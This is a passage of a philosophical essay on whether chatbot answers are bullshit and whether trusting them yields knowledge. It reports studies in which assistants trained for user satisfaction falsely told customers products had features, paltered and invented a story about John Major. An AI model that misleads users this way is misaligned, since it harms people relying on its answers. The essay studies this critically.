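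Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to all four conditions. Some instead define bullshitting as speaking without adequate evidence, which would make every unwarranted claim bullshit. On Frankfurt's account, whether an unwarranted claim is bullshit depends on how the model produces it.

### Soft and hard bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's account to ChatGPT in 2024. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what they are trying to do, and soft bullshit if not.

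They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions, because without intentions it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have are to produce convincing, humanlike text. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they conclude that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things".

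Hicks and colleagues regard the claim that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit as more controversial. It depends on whether ChatGPT's function of imitating a human speaker counts as an intention. If it does, ChatGPT is passing itself off as an ordinary partner in conversation.

The first half of their argument isn't enough on its own, because a rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertions. The second half describes pretraining better than later training, when developers can also train a model to give correct answers.

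### Does indifference need a mind?

Hicks and colleagues take indifference to be simply the absence of concern for truth. Fisher grants this for the sake of argument but raises another difficulty. Frankfurt's bullshitter says things, and on the standard view saying something requires intentions. If models have no intentions, they don't say anything in this sense, so they cannot be indifferent to the truth of what they say.

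In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for understanding their mistakes.

DeVilling tries to avoid the problem by defining bullshit without reference to minds. A communication is bullshit when how forcefully it asserts something depends on the expected effect on the audience rather than on the evidence. DeVilling argues that training on human feedback produces bullshit by design, because people's ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, while truth "carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes the model towards it. That is too strong, because raters can mark down the errors they notice. But the definition lets researchers test for indifference by checking whether a model's claims change when the facts do.

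### Judging the output instead

Wyatt's *Output first* describes three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan made to Hicks and colleagues in 2025. First, models trained to be correct appear to track the truth to some extent, so they are not wholly indifferent to it. Second, the comparison with people is misleading, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth, but it is doubtful that a model could. Third, the account of Hicks and colleagues makes everything a model writes bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a chatbot's list of five nonexistent philosophy articles with a chatbot's review that identifies real flaws in a draft's arguments. People would call only the list bullshit.

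Gunkel and Coghlan therefore prefer to look for bullshit in faults of the output, such as falsity, exaggeration and shallowness. Wyatt develops this idea from the work of Florian Cova, who describes a waiter in Nice telling a tourist that a dish is "the Prince of the Seas", served in a sauce with an equally grand name. The tourist orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name does correspond to the dish, and an experienced diner might guess what the dish is. Cova calls the name bullshit because it seems much more interesting than it turns out to be.

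On Wyatt's simpler definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This handles the list and the review well, but it does not separate lack of warrant from falsehood. If the van breaks down, the well-supported answer "Tuesday" does not help the customer find out when the package will come, so it seems to count as bullshit. A lucky guess of "Tuesday" does help the customer plan the day, so it might not count, even though Wyatt lists insufficient evidence among the features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit.

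### Fisher's guardrails

Fisher also focuses on how a model produces its answer, but considers the model's procedure instead of a speaker's attitude. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question with a claim it hasn't assessed for truth. Writing a story on request doesn't count, because the user isn't looking for facts.

In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident. ChatGPT placed it at a local event in the summer of 1992 and described Major emerging soaked but smiling. When Fisher repeated the request in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of it. Other users still got false stories from similar prompts, so Fisher does not treat the change as a lasting improvement, but thinks it illustrates what guardrails could do.

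One guardrail would check a finished answer against outside sources before releasing it. Another would identify factual questions at the start and pass them to a database or a calculating program. Fisher argues that with either guardrail, the system would no longer be bullshitting, even if its answer were false or its source poor. Similarly, people who rely on bad evidence are not bullshitting when they say what they believe. A system that checked its answers and released only the false ones would be closer to lying than bullshitting.

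Fisher assumes that a model without such a check does not assess truth at all, but research on refusals suggests otherwise. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities help determine whether the model answers, and GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Whether this counts as assessing a claim is a matter of degree.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference to truth by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They infer this "effective belief" from the model's probabilities and don't require the model to have beliefs in the human sense.

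In their main experiment, an assistant helps a customer choose a product. The researchers measure its belief by asking the model directly whether the product has a certain feature, allowing only the answers "1" for yes and "2" for no. The belief, p, is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the "yes" answer. Another language model then reads what the assistant told the customer and records the claim, y, as 1 if the assistant said the product had the feature and 0 if it said the product did not.

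The Bullshit Index (BI) is one minus the size of the correlation between the two:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose an assistant's estimates that four packages will arrive on Tuesday are 0.9 for package A, 0.7 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. The standard deviation is 0.316. If the assistant says "Tuesday" for A and B and denies it for C and D, then μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2 and q is 0.5. So r = 0.6/0.316 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the index is 0.05. Other patterns of claims give different results:

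| Packages for which the assistant says "Tuesday" | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **A and D** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| **C and D** | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| **A, B and C** | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The assistant that says "Tuesday" for A and D answers independently of its own estimates. The one that says "Tuesday" for C and D says the opposite of what its estimates support, as a liar would. Its index is low because what a liar says also depends on what the liar believes. Only the negative sign of r distinguishes this assistant from the honest one.

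Now suppose A and B both arrive on Thursday. The honest assistant was wrong twice, but its index is still 0.05, because the formula does not include whether its claims are true. Liang and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and reserve "bullshit" for claims made without regard to the model's belief.

The formula does not include the evidence either. An estimate of 0.9 lowers the index equally whether it has no basis or comes from the carrier's record. The index also describes a set of claims, so it can't show whether any single claim is bullshit. If an assistant said "Tuesday" for every package, μ₀ and therefore the index would be undefined, even though the assistant would clearly be indifferent to the truth.

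### What training for satisfaction did

Liang and colleagues used 1,200 scenarios from a simulated shop called Marketplace. A customer asks for a particular feature and chooses among three products, seeing only their prices, while the assistant has a list of their features. In one version of each scenario, the list showed that the cheapest product had the requested feature. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it did not specify whether the product had it.

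They tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the share of answers claiming that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Feature in the assistant's list | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present** | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
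| **Not specified** | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| **Absent** | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one conversation, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. The list showed that two ovens had the button but did not specify whether the cheapest had it. Before the training, the assistant told the customer this. Afterwards, it said that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

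Liang and colleagues call positive claims deceptive both when the feature is absent and when the list does not specify it. But a positive claim about an absent feature is false and contradicts the assistant's evidence, while one about an unspecified feature is unwarranted but might be true of a real oven.

The training also left customers with much less reason to believe a "yes", even when it was right. If the three versions are equally common, the list supported 73 per cent of Llama-3-8B's positive claims before the training but only 39 per cent afterwards.

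The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after the training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it believed, but not much more confused about the products. It still made positive claims more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, so it was not completely indifferent to the truth.

These effects may be larger or smaller in current assistants. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could find out whether the advice was good. Developers who also reward accuracy might get a different result.

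### Four forms of bullshit

Liang and colleagues also classified the language that models use. They adapted four forms from work by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West:

- Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but adds nothing, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering misleads with true statements, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk.
- Weasel words avoid a firm claim, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
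- Unverified claims assert something without evidence, as the assistant did about the cheapest microwave.

All four became more common in Marketplace after the training. Paltering and unverified claims increased most, by 57.8 and 55.6 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the trained assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

The researchers then estimated how much each form harmed the customers' decisions. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims were similarly harmful. Afterwards, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful form. A paltering assistant may have excellent evidence for every sentence, so checking each claim for warrant would not catch the paltering.

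Instructing models to reason before they answered increased empty rhetoric and paltering on BullshitEval, a collection of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommend products. Many of these scenarios include instructions to sell something, such as a used car whose engine misfires. Some of the results may therefore reflect models following sales instructions rather than a general indifference to truth.

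### How reliable are the measurements?

Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to label answers for the four forms of bullshit. To check its labels, they recruited 1,200 people to judge answers from 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and form. The people hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

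The AI judge matched the majority in 90 per cent of cases for unverified claims, 83 per cent for weasel words and 70 per cent for the other two. It always matched in the easy cases, where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning and agreed with it 89 to 96 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

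The judge could also mark an honest hedge as bullshit under the category of weasel words. Its instructions give "might" and "could" as examples, but a model with weak evidence ought to use such words.

This disagreement matters less for the figures on unspecified and absent features. For those, the judge only had to check whether the assistant said a product had a feature, which is much easier than deciding whether a sentence is empty.

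The Bullshit Index is less convincing on BullshitEval, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, close to complete indifference to truth. Liang and colleagues used only scenarios whose prompts stated a drawback, such as a fund's high risks. A model that believed its prompt would accept nearly all of these drawbacks as real, leaving little variation in belief for its claims to follow. The method also recorded whether the assistant disclosed the drawback, so it counted silence the same as denial. The published correlations don't fit the index's formula either, since a correlation of −0.48 should give an index of 0.52, not 0.952. All six pairs of correlations and index scores would fit if the correlations were ten times smaller, so a decimal point was probably misplaced.

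In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told newer models to disregard the truth. They gave 210 multiple-choice questions to Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B, instructed each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter, and counted the tokens it used for reasoning before it answered. All three models used the fewest tokens as truth-tellers. The researchers had expected the bullshitter to use the fewest, since it doesn't need to work out what is true.

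That result does not contradict Liang and colleagues. Morales and colleagues told the models to think carefully, step by step, in every role, so a model could have solved the question first and then considered what a bullshitter would answer. Acting indifferent on request may take effort even if indifference learned in training does not.

### Which unwarranted claims are bullshit?

The three accounts based on how a model produces its claims classify the same answers differently. In the table, "soft bullshit" follows Hicks and colleagues, "mindless bullshitting" follows Fisher, and the last column applies the idea behind the Bullshit Index to a single claim.

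| Answer | Warranted? | Soft bullshit? | Mindless bullshitting? | Disregards the model's estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Paris is the capital of France", from memory and unchecked** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **"Tuesday", with no record and an estimate of 20%** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **"Tuesday", with no record and an estimate of 95%** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **"Tuesday", checked against an unreliable website** | No | Yes | No | No |
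| **"Tuesday", checked against the carrier's record, but the van breaks down** | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Soft bullshit covers every unwarranted claim a model makes, but only because it covers everything a model writes, so the label can't help a customer decide which answers to trust. A much narrower criterion is whether the model disregards its own estimate of what is likely. This identifies an assistant that gives a day it estimates to be unlikely, but misses one that has become confident for no good reason.

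Fisher's definition comes closest to lack of warrant. It covers the answer that nobody checked, whether or not the package arrives on Tuesday, and leaves out the honest mistake about the van. But it also covers "Paris is the capital of France", which a model can reliably get right from memory, and leaves out an answer that an assistant carefully checked against an unreliable website. That assistant wasn't bullshitting, because it took the truth into account, but the customer still has no good reason to expect the package on Tuesday.

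## Can a true answer from a language model fail to be knowledge?

Suppose an assistant with no tracking data guesses that a package will arrive on Tuesday, and it does. The assistant had no warrant for the claim, but the customer may have had a fairly good reason to believe it, because the assistant had been right about nearly everything else they had asked. Even then, most philosophers would deny that the customer's reasonable, true belief was knowledge. They disagree about what is missing, and their answers affect how much anyone can learn by trusting a language model.

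### A sheep, a package and a coffee house

According to the traditional analysis set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and good evidence or reasoning supports the belief. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. In a well-known later variation, retold in the New Statesman (2024), Smith looks across a field and believes there is a sheep in it. He is looking at a large dog, but a sheep is grazing behind it. His belief is true and reasonable, but its truth has nothing to do with what he saw.

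A language model's answer can be warranted and still be right only by luck. Suppose an assistant looks up a customer's package in the carrier's database, but a clerk has swapped two labels, so the record describes someone else's delivery. The record gives Tuesday as the delivery date, and the customer's own package happens to be due on Tuesday too. The assistant's answer is warranted and true, but the customer still doesn't know when the package will arrive.

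In the opening example, the assistant's guess was correct by luck. Schneider describes a similar case between two people in *Chatbot Epistemology*. A speaker suffering from a delusion directs a listener to a coffee house on Union Street, where a real one happens to have opened the day before. According to Schneider, the speaker didn't know about it. The listener didn't know either, even though it was sensible to trust someone who usually gives good directions. A person who believes a chatbot's lucky guess is like that listener, and experiments that count lucky truths suggest that this is not rare.

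### Reasons and reliable processes

Access internalism is the view that knowledge requires reasons the believer is aware of. Schneider thinks that, applied to chatbots, it would require users to understand how the system reached its answer, or at least to have an expert's word for it. Hardly anyone could meet that standard, and it seems too strict, since people learn from encyclopaedias without knowing how their authors reasoned. A user can have a more modest reason for believing an answer, such as that the model has answered many similar questions correctly.

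Reliabilism does not require the believer to have any such reason. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs need not be 100 per cent but must be well above half. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. The power makes him believe that the president is in New York, and BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified. Someone who believes a chatbot without any idea of its track record is in much the same position as Norman.

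Philosophers disagree about whether language models are reliable. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that they reliably pass on information that people have already established, so their users can have reliabilist justification. But Hila reserves the word "knowledge" for people who also grasp the reasons. Schneider, writing mainly about the models of August 2024, denies that they are reliable, because they hallucinate and because nobody can fully explain how they work. The second reason is weak because, as Schneider points out when explaining reliabilism, most people cannot explain how their eyes work either.

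Whether a process is reliable also depends on how one describes it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, discuss someone who sees a maple tree and believes that it is a maple. One can describe the process behind the belief as vision, which is fairly reliable, or as recognising the shape of a maple leaf, which is much more reliable. Similarly, when Gemini 3 Pro says that Paris is the capital of France, one can describe it as answering a factual question or as naming a capital city. The model got many of SimpleQA's difficult questions wrong, but it would presumably get nearly every capital right. A reliabilist who defends trust in language models therefore has to specify which models to trust and on which questions.

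### A teacher who does not believe her lessons

People learn much of what they know from testimony, by believing what others tell them. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that an informant deserves trust as a person only if they present what they believe to be true. Pritchard illustrates this with Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because her job requires it, but doesn't believe it. Pritchard expects that her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out. In Pritchard's view, a language model cannot meet this condition because it neither understands nor believes anything.

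However, people can still learn from a model. Pritchard accepts that the pupils can and should rely on what the teacher tells them. Lackey devised the example to show that pupils can gain knowledge their teacher lacks. The teacher's lessons reliably follow what biologists have established, even if she privately rejects it.

Philosophers have also debated whether a machine can give testimony. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks that beliefs gained from conversational systems fit neither the usual account of testimony nor that of instruments. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends AI testimony and treats Freiman's intermediate category of "quasi-testimony" as unnecessary. The choice of category doesn't settle whether users gain knowledge, since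 a calculator gives no testimony and people still learn the answers to sums from it.

### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

Pritchard's main argument does not depend on whether a model has beliefs. It grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that its answers are very probably accurate, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A person knows something only if their belief is safe, which means that they formed it in a way that could not easily have led to a false belief.
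2. Generative AI could easily give a false answer, even though it usually gives a true one.
3. So a person who believes something only because generative AI said so does not know it.

Pritchard separates safety from reliability by imagining a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. It is reliable, but nobody should trust it, because it could easily have stayed shut. Pritchard adds that skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main one has a low success rate.

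The parachute example is less clear than it looks, because a 1 per cent chance of death is far too high whatever one thinks about safety. A reserve that failed independently at the same rate would also reduce the chance of both failing to one in 10,000, so improved odds alone could explain why people carry one. In *AI and Bullshit*, Pritchard (2026) also discusses an alarm clock that works 99 per cent of the time but occasionally fails for no apparent reason. Most people would probably use that clock on an ordinary morning but set a second one before a job interview, so how much reliability they want seems to depend on what is at stake.

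In Pritchard's lottery example, a ticket has one chance in 10 million of winning, and its owner concludes from the odds alone that it has lost. The owner is almost certainly right but doesn't know that the ticket has lost, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. If the owner reads the result in a respected newspaper, they do know, even though newspapers probably misprint results more often than once in 10 million times. So probability alone does not explain the difference. Pritchard argues that the newspaper could not easily have been wrong, because it takes care to print the right numbers.

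Pritchard supports the second premise mainly by pointing to hallucinations. A human expert may be mistaken or lie, but according to Pritchard a hallucinating model does neither. When a user objects, the model usually withdraws the false claim at once, which a liar would have little reason to do. Pritchard takes this as a sign of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". But models trained on human feedback tend to match their users' beliefs, as Schneider notes, so they may withdraw true claims as well. A quick retraction is therefore weak evidence of how the model produced the original claim.

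Pritchard also mentions pairs of images that look identical to people. A model may describe one correctly and get the other completely wrong because of a tiny difference in the pixels. This is close to what "unsafe" means, since a trivial change turns a right answer into a wrong one. However, researchers usually have to search for such a change, so the examples show that a model can make these errors, but not that it could easily make one about an ordinary photograph.

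### Could "Paris" easily have been wrong?

Pritchard treats generative AI, but not newspapers, as a single source of information. Lottery results in a newspaper are safe because newspapers take care over them, even if the same newspaper prints unreliable rumours about footballers. By that standard, a model's answer about the capital of France should not count as unsafe merely because the same model makes up birthdays.

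An answer can be unsafe in two ways. The model might easily have given a different answer, or the facts might easily have been different while the answer stayed the same.

| True answer | Could the model easily have answered differently? | Could the facts easily have differed without changing the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| **"Paris is the capital of France"** | No | No |
| **An obscure person's birthday, guessed correctly** | Yes | Yes |
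| **"Tuesday", without a record but repeated every time** | No | Yes |
| **"Tuesday", copied from the carrier's accurate record** | No | No |

France could not easily have had a different capital, and if it had, the model's training text would have reflected that. The third answer in the table is as stable as the first, but only because the model always makes the same guess, so the assistant would still have said "Tuesday" if the package had been due on Thursday.

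Pritchard could reply that safety depends on how the user forms the belief. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot says will form false beliefs about birthdays, and their belief about Paris comes from the same habit. Whether this makes the belief about Paris unsafe depends on which beliefs count as formed in the same way, so the generality problem arises for safety too. But it would be strange if being gullible about birthdays stopped someone from learning the capital of France. A reader who trusts every page of a good atlas, including one with a misprint, still learns from the other pages. The case for knowledge is stronger if the user trusts chatbots only on facts that any atlas contains.

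Pritchard cites the reliabilist Orestis Palermos, who argued in 2015 that reliability can entail safety if it is not defined purely as a success rate. Pritchard is sceptical but does not need to refute this, because the paper uses "reliable" only in the statistical sense.

The argument therefore seems right about questions on which a model often guesses and the user can't tell when, but it is too broad as a claim about every question. Many questions fall between capitals and obscure birthdays, and the wording of an answer rarely indicates how safe it is. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources do not solve this problem for chatbots.

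### Testing how far an answer holds

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn the idea behind safety into a test. They study recommendations, for which there may be no correct answer to compare with, and use "warrant" for the range of circumstances in which a recommendation remains supported. Their method changes the prompt step by step and records when the model changes its choice. Suppose a model recommends the train over the plane for a trip from London to Paris. The changes might look like this:

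| Change to the prompt | Grade if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|
| **Ask again in the same words** | No warrant |
| **Name the plane before the train** | No warrant |
| **Add that the traveller lives beside an airport** | Conditional warrant |
| **Ask about trips between European capitals in general** | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that stays the same under all four kinds of change has strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc applied the method to 100 choices between two options and compared the grades with the opinions of independent people. For all seven models tested, people agreed with one another more about recommendations with higher grades, though the link was not statistically significant for one model. In a second set of 40 choices, which experts had graded in advance, the models' average grades generally rose with the experts' grades.

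Agreement among people is weak evidence of warrant, because people can share a misconception. A model that had learned the misconception from their writing might repeat it however the prompt was changed, and receive the highest grade. The method also changes only the prompt, not the facts, so it could expose an assistant that gives a different weekday each time but would miss one that always guesses "Tuesday".

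Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, consider what a system must offer its users instead of how stable its answers are. They propose three conditions for warranted reliance, all of them necessary:

- **Epistemic humility:** the system shows where its competence ends and what the user should do about it, and keeps doing so when the user presses for confirmation.
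- **Epistemic access:** the user can see which evidence supports a claim and how strongly, and can challenge the answer.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system treats users and affected communities as people with knowledge of their own.

The first two conditions would help users tell a grounded answer from a guess. A system can be wrong and still meet the condition of humility, as long as it flags the claim as unverified. But the conditions are probably not all necessary, since people rightly rely on calculators, which offer no humility and little access. The third condition affects warrant when a system ignores something relevant that the user knows, such as a patient's description of a symptom. In other cases, disregarding people may be unjust without weakening the support for the system's claims.

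### Checking an answer afterwards

Pritchard's conclusion is about people who trust generative AI without checking its answers. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with its help if they check its answers and find independent support. If an assistant guesses "Tuesday" and the customer then phones the carrier, who also says "Tuesday", the customer now has warrant. But the assistant had none when it made the claim, and the phone call gives the customer no reason to trust its next guess.

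The check has to be independent of whatever produced the answer. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, checked *Varghese* by asking ChatGPT, which had supplied the case, whether it was real. Asking a second model may not help if it learned the same mistake from the same texts.

Checking every answer also uses up much of the time the model saved. A more efficient approach would be to check enough answers of one kind to learn when the model goes wrong, then examine only the doubtful ones. Some scientists already use generative AI in roughly this way.

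### AlphaFold and errors that scientists can anticipate

Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that hallucinations threaten science only when researchers cannot anticipate them. Rathkopf defines a corrosive hallucination as an error that changes what researchers conclude or do, is not a deliberate simplification such as a frictionless surface, and is more likely in conditions that researchers have no systematic way to identify.

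Whether an output is an error can depend on how people use it. Rathkopf mentions a website that generates photographs of cats. Someone who takes one for a picture of a particular cat is mistaken, because no such cat exists, but people can use the pictures to learn what cats generally look like without being mistaken.

The main scientific example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and how they interact with other molecules. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, and the system may invent a plausible one for them. Rathkopf describes two safeguards. Knowledge of physics and chemistry shapes the training, and the system gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score called pLDDT. A component of the network learns from experimentally determined structures how large the prediction's errors tend to be, and uses this to estimate the score.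 Regions with low scores usually appear as loose, noodle-like strands, which biologists know not to take literally.

In describing the first safeguard, Rathkopf mistakenly says that AlphaFold 3 was trained with penalties for physically impossible structures, such as ones with overlapping atoms. AlphaFold 2 used such penalties, but the developers of AlphaFold 3 reported in 2024 that their new design made them unnecessary. Theory still enters through the training data, because scientists used physics and chemistry to work out the structures in it. But the confidence scores now matter more than Rathkopf's account suggests. Rathkopf writes that high-scoring predictions have matched later experiments with remarkable consistency, but gives no figures.

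The weather model GenCast produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and forecasters treat disagreement among them, rather than a separate score, as a sign of uncertainty. To test this, researchers divide the typical spread of the forecasts by the typical error of their average. If the forecasts usually differ from their average by 2 degrees and the average is usually wrong by 2 degrees, the ratio is 1, and the spread is a good guide to the size of the error. GenCast's ratio stayed close to 1 at a range of lead times.

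The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that AI helps scientists discover hypotheses, while experiments justify them. On this view, the confidence scores are useful but do not justify a prediction. Justification comes later, when researchers test a predicted protein in the laboratory or wait to see whether it rains. Rathkopf replies that people need justification sooner than that. Skiers in remote mountains use GenCast's forecasts to decide whether to set out, just as the customer needs to know on Sunday whether to stay at home on Tuesday.

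Rathkopf's definition covers only errors, so it leaves out predictions that are right by luck. The screening covers them too, because a biologist who ignores regions with low scores will discard some correct structures along with the false ones. The biologist then has better grounds for relying on the rest. Pritchard might still ask whether a false structure could easily receive a high score. Rathkopf, a reliabilist, thinks it is enough that such errors are rare and that researchers know where to expect them.

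An ordinary chatbot gives its users much less basis for judging its claims, since it seldom attaches a tested score to each one. Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models will eventually become as dependable as specialised ones.

### Machine-checked proofs

Rathkopf sets pure mathematics aside because it has no physical system to misrepresent. But mathematics is the clearest case in which people gain knowledge from a model's output by checking it, because a model can write a proof in a form that a computer can check step by step.

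Dalton (2025), in *Can We Still Know?*, argues that Gettier's problem does not affect mathematics, because a rigorous proof leaves no room for luck. That is true of someone who follows a correct proof. But a reader may have good reason to trust a long proof that contains an unnoticed mistake, and the theorem may be true anyway. The reader's belief is then reasonable, but true only by luck, like Smith's belief about the sheep.

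Such cases also show why safety has to concern how someone forms a belief. A theorem could not have been false, so neither could a person's belief in it, even if they guessed it by tossing a coin. They still don't know the theorem, because the same method could easily have led them to a false belief.

A proof checker such as Lean removes this kind of luck. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so the reader's grounds for believing the theorem are just as strong if a model failed a thousand times before finding a proof that works. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) suggests that companies could build such tools into their services so that users wouldn't have to rely on a model's own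 reasoning for proofs.

The guarantee depends on the kernel working correctly and the axioms not contradicting one another. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof or add an extra axiom, but it can list everything a theorem assumes, so a careful reader can find these.

Lean can check a proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Formally, for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because 3 and 5 satisfy it for every n. Lean would accept the proof, and someone who read only the English title would think that it had verified the conjecture.

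Definitions can cause subtler mistakes. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula that uses this subtraction may therefore mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. Sign errors can also go undetected. Lean would reject a proof step that did not follow because of a wrong sign, but if the error were in the theorem statement, it would accept a valid proof of the unintended theorem.

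Readers therefore still have to check that the formal statement and the definitions behind it match the claim in ordinary language, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. They also have to judge whether the result is new and important. A reader can know that a theorem is true without understanding why, and Hila worries that people will settle for this kind of knowledge. When a model writes a proof only in ordinary language, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves or translate it into a language that a computer can check.

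## Are unwarranted claims a category of their own, or just error?

Someone who calls a chatbot's guess about a package "just an error" may mean that an unwarranted claim is no different from a false one. They may also mean that people have always guessed and made things up, so AI adds nothing new. These are separate issues, because unwarranted claims could be a real category without being unique to machines.

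### Five tests

Five tests help to decide whether lack of warrant is a different fault from falsehood:

1. Can a claim have one fault without the other?
2. Do the two faults have different causes?
3. Do they need different repairs?
4. Do they break different rules of speech?
5. Does responsibility for them work differently?

A claim can be unwarranted but true, like a lucky guess, or warranted but false, as in the example of the package whose van broke down. This independence alone is weak evidence that unwarranted claims are a category of their own. Spelling mistakes also vary independently of falsehood, and nobody thinks misspelled claims are an important category in the theory of knowledge.

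A stricter test is whether the claims in a category share a cause. Suppose an assistant without tracking data tells two customers that their packages will arrive on Tuesday, and only one does. Both answers were produced in the same way, though one was true and the other false. A false answer based on the carrier's record would have a different cause. Sorting answers by warrant therefore groups them by cause better than sorting them by truth does. The grouping is still loose, because an assistant can lack warrant after never looking for evidence, ignoring the evidence it had, or learning a popular misconception.

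Unwarranted claims also need a different repair from false ones. A wrong date needs correcting, while a "Tuesday" that was right by luck needs evidence or a hedge. In Bronder's experiment with incomplete tables, for example, the model kept all 11 of its lucky answers after looking up the missing values. If the assistant consulted the record and the van then broke down, the customer needs a new date, but the assistant can keep consulting the record as before.

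Giving a model evidence doesn't always stop it from hallucinating. Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?* cites a Stanford study of legal research tools that supply a model with documents to answer from. The tools did better than general chatbots but still hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

### Which rule does a lucky guess break?

A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may assert something. Philosophers have proposed several, including these three:

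- The truth norm: assert that p only if p is true.
- The reasonable-to-believe norm: assert that p only if it is reasonable for you to believe that p.
- The knowledge norm: assert that p only if you know that p.

Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge norm and thinks it helps define assertion, as the rules of chess define chess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for the norm. People often challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", and the speaker can't answer the challenge by saying they never claimed to know. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. It also seems wrong to state flatly, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though it almost certainly will.

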